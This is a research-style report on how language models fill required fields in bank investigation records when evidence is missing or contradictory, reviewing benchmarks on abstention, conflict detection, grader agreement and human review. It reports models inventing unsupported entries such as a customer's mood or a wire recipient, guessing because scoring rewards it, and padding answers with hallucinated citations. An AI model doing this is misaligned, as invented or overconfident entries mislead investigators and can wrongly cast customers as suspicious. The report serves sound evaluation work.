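| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum number of entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available" in the free-text field. The closed list had no such option, so the model inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated".

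Suppose a bank's template has a required field for the recipient's relationship to the customer, and it accepts only "family", "business partner" or "customer's own account". T6 supports none of them. A feature such as OpenAI's Structured Outputs would enforce the list, so any model that completed the form would enter an unsupported statement. If a verifier sent the draft back, the model could only swap one unsupported entry for another. The bank can fix this by adding "unknown" to the list or letting the field hold null. A required field can still accept null, because "required" means only that the field must appear in the output.

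An instruction not to guess worked less well than an escape value. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction had cut the rate of invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields only, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to zero because it entered null in every field, and Opus avoided inventing sentiment with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten attempts, so even ten inventions out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%.

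Results from one kind of record may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of the required forms for posts but never invented anything about the customer in a ticket. This may be because the ticket form asked for the customer's exact words, which made the missing information more obvious. Usman expects similar failures in medical records and incident reports but has not tested them. A bank would therefore need to test its own templates with its own model.

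### Scoring a blank

A blank is correct if the source contains no value and wrong if it does. Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both called ExtractBench, score blanks this way. Each gives a model documents and a template to fill in, then compares the completed template with a reference version.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), from the company Contextual AI, distinguishes three states: a value, an explicit null and a field that is missing from the output. If the model leaves out a field that has a value in the reference, the error is an omission, which loses true information. If the model gives a value where the reference has null, the error is a hallucination, which can introduce false information.

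*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), from the software company LlamaIndex, treats a missing field as null. It gives credit for a correct blank and penalizes all errors in a single field equally. The table applies both schemes to the wire transfer in the invented alert.

| Field | Correct entry | Draft's entry | Ferguson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $45,000 | $45,000 | Correct | Correct |
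| Amount | $45,000 | $54,000 | Wrong value | Wrong |
| Amount | $45,000 | Field left out | Omission | Wrong |
| Recipient | Null | Null | Correct | Correct |
| Recipient | Null | "Brother" | Hallucination | Wrong |

The invented brother is probably worse for a bank than the missing amount, because an investigator can see a gap and fill it. Only the first scheme distinguishes invented values from missing ones, but its main results combine all errors into one pass rate, so they do not show how often the models invented a value.

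The second scheme can also reward a guess. Suppose a model estimates that a smudged field has a 40% chance of containing "Reyes", a 35% chance of being blank and a 25% chance of containing some other name. Answering "Reyes" earns the most credit on average, although it is more likely to be wrong than right.

Zhang and colleagues show both kinds of error in one of their examples, a health insurance payment statement. The statement gives a status for each claim but leaves the status of the individual services blank. Datalab's software copied the claim's status into those blanks. Claude Code correctly left them empty but omitted two amounts that were on the page, $716 and $696.

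Ferguson and colleagues suspect that strictly enforcing a template can lower accuracy, because a model can no longer skip a difficult field. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% when OpenAI's software enforced the template. But two of the other three models that could read these long documents did slightly better with enforcement, so the evidence is weak.

### Different reasons for a blank

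If a template has only one code for an empty field, a reviewer cannot tell why the field is empty. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes this problem in a project that used a language model to extract data from articles about a metal-coating process. When the model left out a field, either the article did not report the information or the model had missed it. The researchers initially flagged every article with missing or unexpected fields for people to relabel.

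Separate values would tell a reviewer what to do next.

| Value | Example from a bank alert | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | T6 gives no recipient for the wire | Request the full payment record |
| Not applicable | The number of a currency transaction report, when no day's cash passed $10,000 | Nothing |
| Unreadable | A scanned wire form has a smudged name | Find the original form |

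Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for checkboxes on scanned forms. They count an unmarked box as "false" and a box on a page missing from the filing as null.

Extra values help only if the model applies them consistently. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested this on hospital discharge summaries. The template had 17 fields for facts such as whether the patient had cognitive impairment. The model was to answer "yes" if the summary confirmed the fact, "no" if the summary explicitly ruled it out, and "not documented" if the summary did not mention it. Three prompts asked for the same fields in different words.

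Across 6,500 summaries, the small model GPT-5.4 nano gave conflicting answers to different prompts 24,523 times.

| Conflicting answers | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

The prompts rarely led to opposite answers. Most disagreements were over whether the answer was an explicit "no" or was not documented. The full-size GPT-5.4 was no more consistent overall than the small model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the typical agreement between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. After Murin merged "no" with "not documented", agreement rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one.

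Merging categories tends to raise agreement, so part of that increase is automatic. The study also had no answer key from human readers, and three prompts can produce the same wrong answer. An automated procedure had rewritten one prompt to bring its answers closer to those of the other two, so prompts that people wrote independently might produce answers that differ more.

The difference between "no" and "not documented" can matter a great deal in a bank record. Suppose a field records whether the customer explained where the cash came from. "No" suggests that the bank asked and got no explanation, while "not documented" may mean that nobody asked. Confusing the two in a suspicious activity report could make an ordinary customer look evasive. Murin suggests either merging the two values or recording in a separate field whether the information was documented. The second option seems better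 for a bank, with one field for whether the documents address the question and another for the answer.

### Coverage, errors and the reward for guessing

A model that left every field blank would never invent an answer, but it would be useless. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore recommends measuring coverage, the share of questions the model answers, separately from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

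Suppose two systems are given the same 100 fields to fill in, and the evidence contains the correct value for every field. System A answers all 100. System B gives the same answers as System A for 60 fields and leaves the other 40 blank.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 57 |
| Wrong | 20 | 3 |
| Blank | 0 | 40 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Risk | 20% | 5% |

A has higher overall accuracy, at 80% against 57% for B, because blanks count as wrong answers. When blanks count as right instead, B does better, with wrong answers in 3% of all fields against 20% for A. A bank can't choose between the systems on either figure alone.

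Scoring by accuracy alone also rewards guessing, because an answer with probability p of being right gets p points on average, while a blank gets none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used language model tests they examined use this kind of scoring.

They propose taking points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns p − (1 − p)k on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, they set k to t/(1 − t). Answering then beats a blank if:

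p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

| Required confidence (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | System A's score | System B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 30 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2 for a required confidence of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

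The preferred system changes between the second and third rows. Of A's 40 extra answers, 23 (57.5%) are right and 17 are wrong. They are worth having only if the minimum confidence the bank requires is below 57.5%. The bank might accept that for a field that an investigator always checks, but it is unlikely to for the name of a wire's recipient.

### Telling the model about the penalty

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating in the instructions how confident a model must be to answer rather than abstain. In practice, models have mostly failed to adjust. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer and found that models kept answering, which pushed their scores far below zero. With a 10-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident. Telling models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer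 made almost no difference.

Applying the rule outside the model worked better. The model outputs an answer and a confidence level, and a program discards the answer if the confidence is too low. This depends on the confidence being realistic, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that models' confidence tends to be too high.

Training can directly discourage confident wrong answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if the stated confidence is 90% and 0.01 points if it is 10%.

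Another approach is to train a model to select which answers to keep. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), such a selector for Qwen3-14B had higher coverage and lower risk than a confidence-based filter on a set of trivia questions. The paper does not present this as evidence of reliable abstention on other kinds of question.

How a prompt offers the option to abstain can matter more than the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews research in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction sharply reduced the coverage of Llama 3 8B, a small model. In the same body of research, adding "Unknown" to the choices in true-or-false questions led to too many abstentions. The option that stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing reactions could therefore make another model leave out facts that are in the evidence.

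### Blanks that should have been filled

A verifier can cause the same problem. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a system that extracts details from published reviews and checks them against the text. The researchers examined the output for 60 reviews and found many cases where the checking step had blanked information that the model had extracted correctly. These were mostly details spread across several passages. A verifier could also blank the $47,500 total in the invented alert, because no single document states it.

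A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions does not by itself show that a model can distinguish them from answerable ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) compared models' responses to questions about invented and real concepts. Many models abstained mainly on the invented concepts. But the three that abstained most often, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real concepts, so part of their success may reflect a general tendency to abstain.

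Skipping many questions may also improve accuracy only slightly. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), one method answered only 39% to 44% of the harder questions, and its accuracy on them was still 8.5 percentage points lower than on easier questions. The gap was 10.6 points when it had to answer everything. Two language models in the same study, one of them Qwen3, never used the option to skip a question.

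The kind of error a model makes may depend on its size. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that large models tend to answer wrongly when the evidence is insufficient, while small ones abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient. The small models in Usman's test hardly ever abstained, so this pattern does not hold for every task.

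Usman also gave four commercial models tickets that included the transcript, and all four filled in every required field correctly in 20 out of 20 cases. This shows that their earlier refusals were a response to the missing evidence, but not how often they would wrongly choose "insufficient evidence" on a form that offers it.

A bank could measure both errors by running each of its past cases twice, once with the full evidence and once without the document that contains a particular fact. An entry for that fact in the second run would be an invention, and a blank in the first would be an omission. Some fields don't need the model's judgement. For example, a program can enter "not found" for T6's empty recipient field before the model starts writing.

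## What do models report when the evidence conflicts?

When evidence conflicts, a model can copy its answer from a real document, whereas when evidence is missing it must either leave a blank or invent something. For example, the faulty draft repeated "restaurant owner" from K1 and did not reflect the sale recorded in K2.

### Conflicts that a rule can settle

Versions 2 and 3 of policy TM-4 set different limits, but their dates determine which one applies. Conflicts between original and restated company figures can be resolved similarly. In one task from *Tev* (2026), a collection of long assignments for AI agents, the agent must rebuild a fictitious company's accounts from its filings, including an amended filing that contains only the restated rows. A written policy states which source takes priority, and the agent must record where it found each value.

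A priority rule works only if the newer document reaches the model. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a question about whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The note announcing the fix ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents in a search by similarity of meaning, because it shared little vocabulary with the question. A model that read only the top results would find no conflicting evidence and report the flaw as open. The same problem occurs with court rulings that overturn a precedent and with recalls of approved drugs. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* describes a system that stores each document's issuer, dates and replacements as separate fields, so a program can apply the priority rule before the model writes its answer.

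### Conflicts that need a person

Choosing the newer record doesn't also settle the customer's occupation. K1 has no date in the bundle, and even if it is older, the sale could have fallen through after 20 January. The customer might also own a second restaurant, in which case both documents are right. Someone has to ask the customer or obtain the sale documents.

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test on environmental law enforcement, describes cases in which the evidence conflicts. An inspection report may show a factory operating while its production ledger shows a shutdown, or a manager may say that the treatment equipment ran normally while electricity records show it idle. It isn't possible to tell which record is wrong from its date or rank.

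Some passages only appear to conflict. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) describes a system that flags contradictions in company documents. In its example, one section sets a 90-day probation period and another sets 60 days for part-time staff. A lawyer would probably read the second as an exception to the first.

### Building a test

A tester can insert a contradictory statement into a case with a known answer and compare the model's responses to the two versions. The invented alert would give the following scores.

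| Items supplied | Model's response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| K1 and K2 | "K1 lists a restaurant owner; K2 records a sale" | Correct: both sides, with sources |
| K1 and K2 | "Restaurant owner (K1)" | Silent choice |
| K1 and K2 | "The customer may own a restaurant" | Hedge that does not identify the conflict |
| K1 only | "Restaurant owner (K1)" | Correct |
| K1 only | "The records disagree about the occupation" | False alarm |
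| P1 and P2 | "Version 3 applies (P1)" | Correct use of the priority rule |
| P1 and P2 | "The policies conflict, so the limit is unclear" | Failure to apply the rule |

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a category between reporting a conflict and choosing silently, in which the model picks one side but tells the user it has done so, and the user can then correct it.

The rows with K1 alone are controls, and they matter because most files may contain no contradiction. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o flagged about 79% of the documents that contradicted themselves and 30% of those that didn't. If 50 of a bank's 1,000 files contained a contradiction, a model with those rates would flag about 40 of them and about 280 sound files, so only one flag in eight would be correct.

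A checker can also score well without comparing the documents, such as by learning which phrases tend to appear in faulty ones. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) uses groups of four matched items, half of them inconsistent, to prevent this. Programs given only the report, or only the scores it should agree with, got exactly 50% right. A language model without special training got only 52.7% right when given both, while a trained checker got 98.5%.

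### The same model, solving and checking

The clearest experiment on legal records concerns US income tax. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) started with 91 short cases. They made 108 variants by inserting a contradiction about marital status, filing status or dependants, and another 78 by removing a necessary amount. Six models had to return the tax due, or null if the facts did not determine it.

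In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from Bob. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated her tax as $6,621. When the researchers removed her income, the model returned null. When they added a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, it returned $6,621 again.

The four models that were accurate on the original cases returned null for at most 15% of the contradictory cases and gave the original case's answer for 63% to 76%. When asked in a separate call whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini explicitly identified the conflict between filing jointly and filing separately.

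Sadowski and Chudziak then had a program discard the answer whenever this check reported a contradiction. With this rule, all six models withheld an answer in 71% to 83% of the contradictory cases. False alarms affected at most 5.5% of the original cases and lowered accuracy on them by up to 5.1 percentage points. Repeating the calculation revealed fewer contradictions, since the four accurate models' answers differed between three runs in only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases.

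The form accepted only a number or null, which may explain some of the unreported conflicts. A model that detected a conflict but rated one reading as more likely had nowhere to mention it. The comparison with missing facts is also imperfect, because the researchers removed amounts but contradicted categories such as marital status.

The check caught some types of contradiction more often than others. The four accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those over dependants. "Has a child" and "no dependants" can both be true, because a child counts as a dependant only after meeting tests such as age. K1 and K2 are of this kind, so the lower range is probably more relevant to the restaurant, although it comes from only 21 cases.

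### When search results disagree

Other experiments give the model several documents and ask an ordinary question. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Trained annotators sorted the questions by type of conflict and found no conflict in 161. Each type calls for a different response, and a model grader judged whether the answer responded in the way its type required. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode.

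| Type | Expected response | Ordinary prompt | Model first names the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Outdated or false information | Give the current or correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Present both sides neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% |

When models named the type of conflict first, their score doubled where the sources truly disagreed and fell by a few points where they did not. In the "no conflict" group, a common error was hedging when the answer was clear. Supplying the correct type raised the overall score from 68.3% to 89.3%, so recognising the type of conflict is much of the difficulty. The best model named it correctly only 65.3% of the time.

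The number of documents on each side can also affect a model's answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 500 ambiguous questions, such as Michael Jordan's birth year, which differs for the basketball player and the professor. Some of the documents given to the model contained planted errors. An answer counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly. Giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate raised the score to 34.4%.

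When a question had two valid answers, adding documents that supported one made the model more likely to leave out the other. A bank's files could easily have this imbalance. If staff had copied "restaurant owner" from K1 into three other forms, four documents would support it and one would contradict it, even though the four share a single source.

A follow-up study gives reason to distrust tests with planted conflicts. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted the debate method for a Chinese-English version of the test, where it beat a single call to the model. But a simple rule-based program got every question right, because the planted conflicts followed a template. After the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, the debate method did worse than a single call.

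*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, mostly from 2025, on questions from Chinese companies' own systems, including legal, financial and medical ones. The models recognised between 18.5% (GPT-4.1) and 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1) of 309 conflicts. Only 27 of the conflicts occurred naturally, but models did about as well on them as on the planted ones. The rates cover only cases with a conflict, so they do not measure how often models report a conflict where none exists.

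All 13 models recognised more conflicts when the task included instructions for handling evidence, such as an instruction to report contradictions. Miao and colleagues did not assign these instructions to tasks at random, so differences between the tasks could explain part of the gain.

### Checking one claim against one document

Models do much better when the question is narrow. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that splits an answer into claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method identified 90.1% of 1,280 conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 97.7% of 1,013 controls. In a sample of 50 errors, 28 came from mistakes in the answer key.

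K1 would support the claim "the customer owns a restaurant", and K2 would contradict it. An older method that accepts a claim if any document supports it would accept this one. *ConflictScore* also reports the contradicting share, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 here. Adding three copies of K1 would lower the share to 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.2, so a bank should not assume a low share means the conflict is unimportant.

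The researchers also tested whether asking for balance improves the answers themselves. On 100 contested questions, the share of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims that were in conflict fell only slightly, from 51.3% to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the strongest instruction raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

Finding the conflicting pair may be harder than judging it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 searched for contradictory advice in guidelines for patients with several illnesses and found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. This is a reason for a bank to have a program pair K1 with K2, since both concern the occupation, and then ask the model about that pair alone.

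### A number, a hedge or separate fields

Once a model has noticed a conflict, the template determines how much of it reaches the reviewer.

| Form | Entry for the occupation | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence number | "Restaurant owner, 60%" | The entry may be wrong |
| Hedge | "The customer appears to own a restaurant" | There is some doubt |
| Separate fields | Supporting: K1. Contradicting: K2. Missing: proof of the sale | Which items to compare and what to request |

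The number and the hedge would look the same if K1 were just hard to read. Separate fields show the cause of the doubt, and a program can check that the identifiers exist. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares patients' statements with their medical records. The system cites the conflicting record and also rates the potential for harm as low, medium or high. A bank could similarly mark the occupation as important, because it affects whether the cash has an innocent explanation.

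### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

When a model's confidence is well calibrated, answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, measured this for GPT-5.5 on medical statements, without supplying any documents. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.5 percentage points. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank could use confidence scores of this quality to help decide which records to review first, but not as exact probabilities.

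Training can make models' stated confidence much more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it reduced the share of wrong answers given with high confidence from 88.5% to 3.2% on general knowledge questions. However, in *Look It Up* (2025), web search made models more accurate but also overconfident, which is a concern for any system that retrieves documents before writing.

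None of these studies tested models' confidence when the evidence conflicts. Their questions had known answers, whereas the bundle does not establish the customer's occupation. A reviewer cannot tell from K1 and K2 whether 60% is too high or too low.

### Do reviewers act on it?

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of displaying uncertainty on 192 people. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong, and could search the web or open links. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

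| Display | Effect compared with no display |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers; no increase in agreement with the AI |
| Supporting and opposing arguments, each with a score | The same, and less checking of outside sources |
| Colour marks on uncertain words | More agreement with the AI |

No display reliably made people more accurate. The display of arguments is the closest to separate evidence fields, so the drop in outside checking suggests that such fields could also reduce it. Participants may have felt that the model had already weighed both sides for them. However, the model wrote those arguments, while a conflict field would direct an investigator to K1 and K2. Trained investigators may also behave differently from members of the public answering medical questions.

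No published experiment appears to have given reviewers the same cases with and without a conflict field and compared their decisions, so support for the field comes mainly from argument. Torres and colleagues reason that investigators need to see what remains unclear as well as what supports a decision, but they published no result for their test with conflicting evidence. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* describes a conflicts section that keeps both values with their sources and leaves the decision to a person.

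A model may also leave the field empty, just as most small models in *PhantomFill* left the "unknown" option unused. The tax results suggest having the model fill the field in a separate call before it drafts the record, because the models that overlooked a contradiction while calculating usually reported it when their only task was to check the facts.

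## How far can the error rates themselves be trusted?

Two measures of citation quality can rank the same models in opposite order. Rakhmasari and colleagues found this in September 2026 when they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with their benchmark FinRegQA-EU. The benchmark has 2,138 questions, each with a regulator's official answer.

Two larger models answered the questions, and three model graders scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance and citation quality. The researchers kept 359 pairs of answers where all three graders preferred the same one and at least one grader preferred it strongly. They then made the rejected answers worse, for example by adding a citation to a nonexistent "Regulation (EU) No 9138/2039".

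They trained the small model on these pairs in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other three methods (DPO, Dr. DPO and GRPO) teach it to favour the better answer in each pair. The table shows the results on 100 new questions.

| Training | Average grader score | Citation F1 | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.959 | 0.245 | Not reported |
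| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.281 | 0.181 | 5.11 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 0.229 | 1.59 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 0.223 | 1.93 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 0.229 | 1.79 |

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning got the highest score from the graders and the lowest citation F1, which compares an answer's citations with those in the official answer. Its gains came from staying on topic (0.530), citation quality (0.420) and completeness (0.313), while its accuracy score rose by only 0.023 points. The same model misstated the EU rule on purchases covered by a credit line in a 415-word answer with seven citations. The graders rated that answer's citation quality above that of a correct 24-word answer with one citation.

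The grading method helps explain this. The graders received the official answer but not the law, so they had to judge from memory whether any other cited article existed and was relevant. A long list of specific articles could easily impress them.

Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that most of the extra citations were hallucinated, but a low F1 does not prove this, because extra citations lower the score whether they are correct or invented. Someone would have to look up the extra citations to find out how many were real.

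The experiment also used a very small model, whose accuracy score stayed near 1.6 out of 5 however the researchers trained it. They give no margins of error, so the small differences between the last three methods may well be due to chance.

### How much do graders agree?

Rakhmasari and colleagues measured agreement between their graders on the larger models' answers with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

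The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement between graders and 0 for chance agreement. For accuracy, the three pairs of graders scored between 0.68 and 0.78. For citation quality, two pairs scored 0.345 and 0.413, but the graders Qwen and GLM scored only 0.014. The same pair scored 0.239 on weighted Cohen's kappa, a similar measure that falls less when one grader is consistently stricter, so they probably applied different standards.

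Correcting for chance matters most when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers check 100 citations and each flags two, with no overlap. They agree on 96 of the 100, but chance alone would produce about 3.9 disagreements and they had four, so alpha is just below zero.

Comparisons between models and people need similar care. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a program that uses GPT-4 to check whether medical sources support a model's statements. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

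This does not show that GPT-4 was more accurate than a physician, because a consensus cancels out some individual mistakes. Suppose three physicians and a model are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two physicians will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, but the model will agree with the physicians' majority on 88%, so it scores higher without being more accurate.

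The definition of an error can change a rate even more than the choice of grader. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which one model grader checked the same 100 medical notes under two criteria and reported a hallucination rate of 35.2% under one and 9.1% under the other. In another study the paper reviews, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed some errors, and the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms.

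### Checkers that flag almost everything

*FinVerBench* shows how a useless checker can get a respectable score. Its main comparison gave models 105 sets of financial statements from 43 large US companies, 43 of them unaltered and 62 with one planted error each. Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered statements, including seven that flagged every one.

| Checker | Planted errors found | Unaltered statements flagged | F1 |
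|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.74 |
| Program with fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 0.61 |

GPT-5.5 flagged everything, so its answers gave no information. It still had a higher F1 than the program with fixed rules, which found half the errors with no false alarms. Accuracy can mislead even more, because the full collection has 1,942 faulty sets of statements and only 43 unaltered ones. A program that called every set faulty would be right 97.8% of the time.

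The test itself caused part of the problem, because its statements were simplified and left out some lines, while the prompt listed sums to check as if every line were there. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with the $35.0 billion total for current assets, but the missing lines explain the gap. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the calculation was correct and the discrepancy had a similarly harmless explanation.

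Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also partly due to the test's design. Changing a number by a percentage could turn $532 million into $534.66 million, and the decimals stood out in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After the researchers rounded the planted values, the model found 79.0% of the errors instead of 100%. A few other planted errors were in lines that the models never saw, so *FinVerBench* excludes them.

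The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every unaltered statement, so a bank can't assume that a good result will carry over to a model's next version. *FinVerBench* compared the models using a single prompt and warns against treating the results as a general ranking.

### What human reviewers miss

Most banks that use AI drafts rely on a person to catch the errors, but the best evidence on how well this works comes from medicine. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before sending it.

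The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

Reviewers did better in other studies. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for medical notes, cites a study in which human review lowered clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to notice than a language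 model's, because speech recognition often produces an odd word that stands out, while a wrong total from a language model reads smoothly.

Bank investigators may catch more or fewer errors than physicians answering messages, but an error count from human review is probably too low in either case. If reviewers catch 30% of errors and find two in a batch of records, the true number is probably closer to seven.

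### Correcting a rate for the checker's mistakes

An automated checker can miss errors and raise false alarms, and both affect the rate it reports:

share flagged = (true error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct claims × false alarm rate)

Suppose 2% of the claims in a bank's records are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong claims and flags 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of all claims, more than three times the true rate. If the bank knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards:

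true error rate = (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction is reliable only if those inputs are accurate. With a false alarm rate of 4% instead of 5%, the same calculation gives a true rate of 3.1%, and with 6% it gives 0.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends estimating the checker's accuracy on a sample that people have also labelled. The margin of error should reflect the uncertainty in both that sample and the main test.

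*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for several models without a good reason. The FinRegQA-EU experiment may illustrate the danger. If its graders were more lenient towards answers with many citations, a correction based on the untuned model's answers would have left the supervised fine-tuned model's score too high.

The labelled sample should also come from the records that the bank wants to measure. Fox and colleagues tested a prompt for finding facts that a medical note had left out. In a test set where some notes had planted errors, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean notes, which the researchers had repaired. On real notes from commercial products, it flagged 44.2% of those in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. Some of these flags may have been correct, because real notes leave out more than the repaired ones and the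 earlier checks could have missed those omissions.

For *YouRA* (2026), three people checked 270 hallucinations that model graders had flagged in AI-written research papers and confirmed about three-quarters of them. A fourth person repeated 90 of the checks and agreed only moderately with the others. Checking only flagged items reveals false alarms, but not the errors that the graders missed.

### From claims to records

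An error rate of 2% per claim can leave many records with at least one error. If a record has 20 claims and errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about 33% of such records contain an error. With 50 claims per record, about 64% do.

Errors may cluster in difficult cases, so a bank cannot work out from the error rate per claim alone how many of its records are faulty. If each record has 20 claims and 2% of all claims are wrong, the share of records with an error could range from 2%, if every claim in those records is wrong, to 40%, if no record has more than one error.

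*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates per statement and per answer for seven models, tested with SourceCheckup on 800 medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

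If those errors were independent, an answer with two statements would have a 51% chance of containing an unsupported one, and an answer with five would have an 83% chance. The study checked about ten statement-source pairs per answer, so most answers probably had more than two statements. The unsupported statements were therefore probably concentrated in some answers.

### How many records are enough?

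Suppose a bank checks 100 randomly chosen records and finds a policy hallucination in two of them. The Wilson method, which *FinVerBench* uses, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 7%, so the true rate could plausibly be more than three times the measured 2%.

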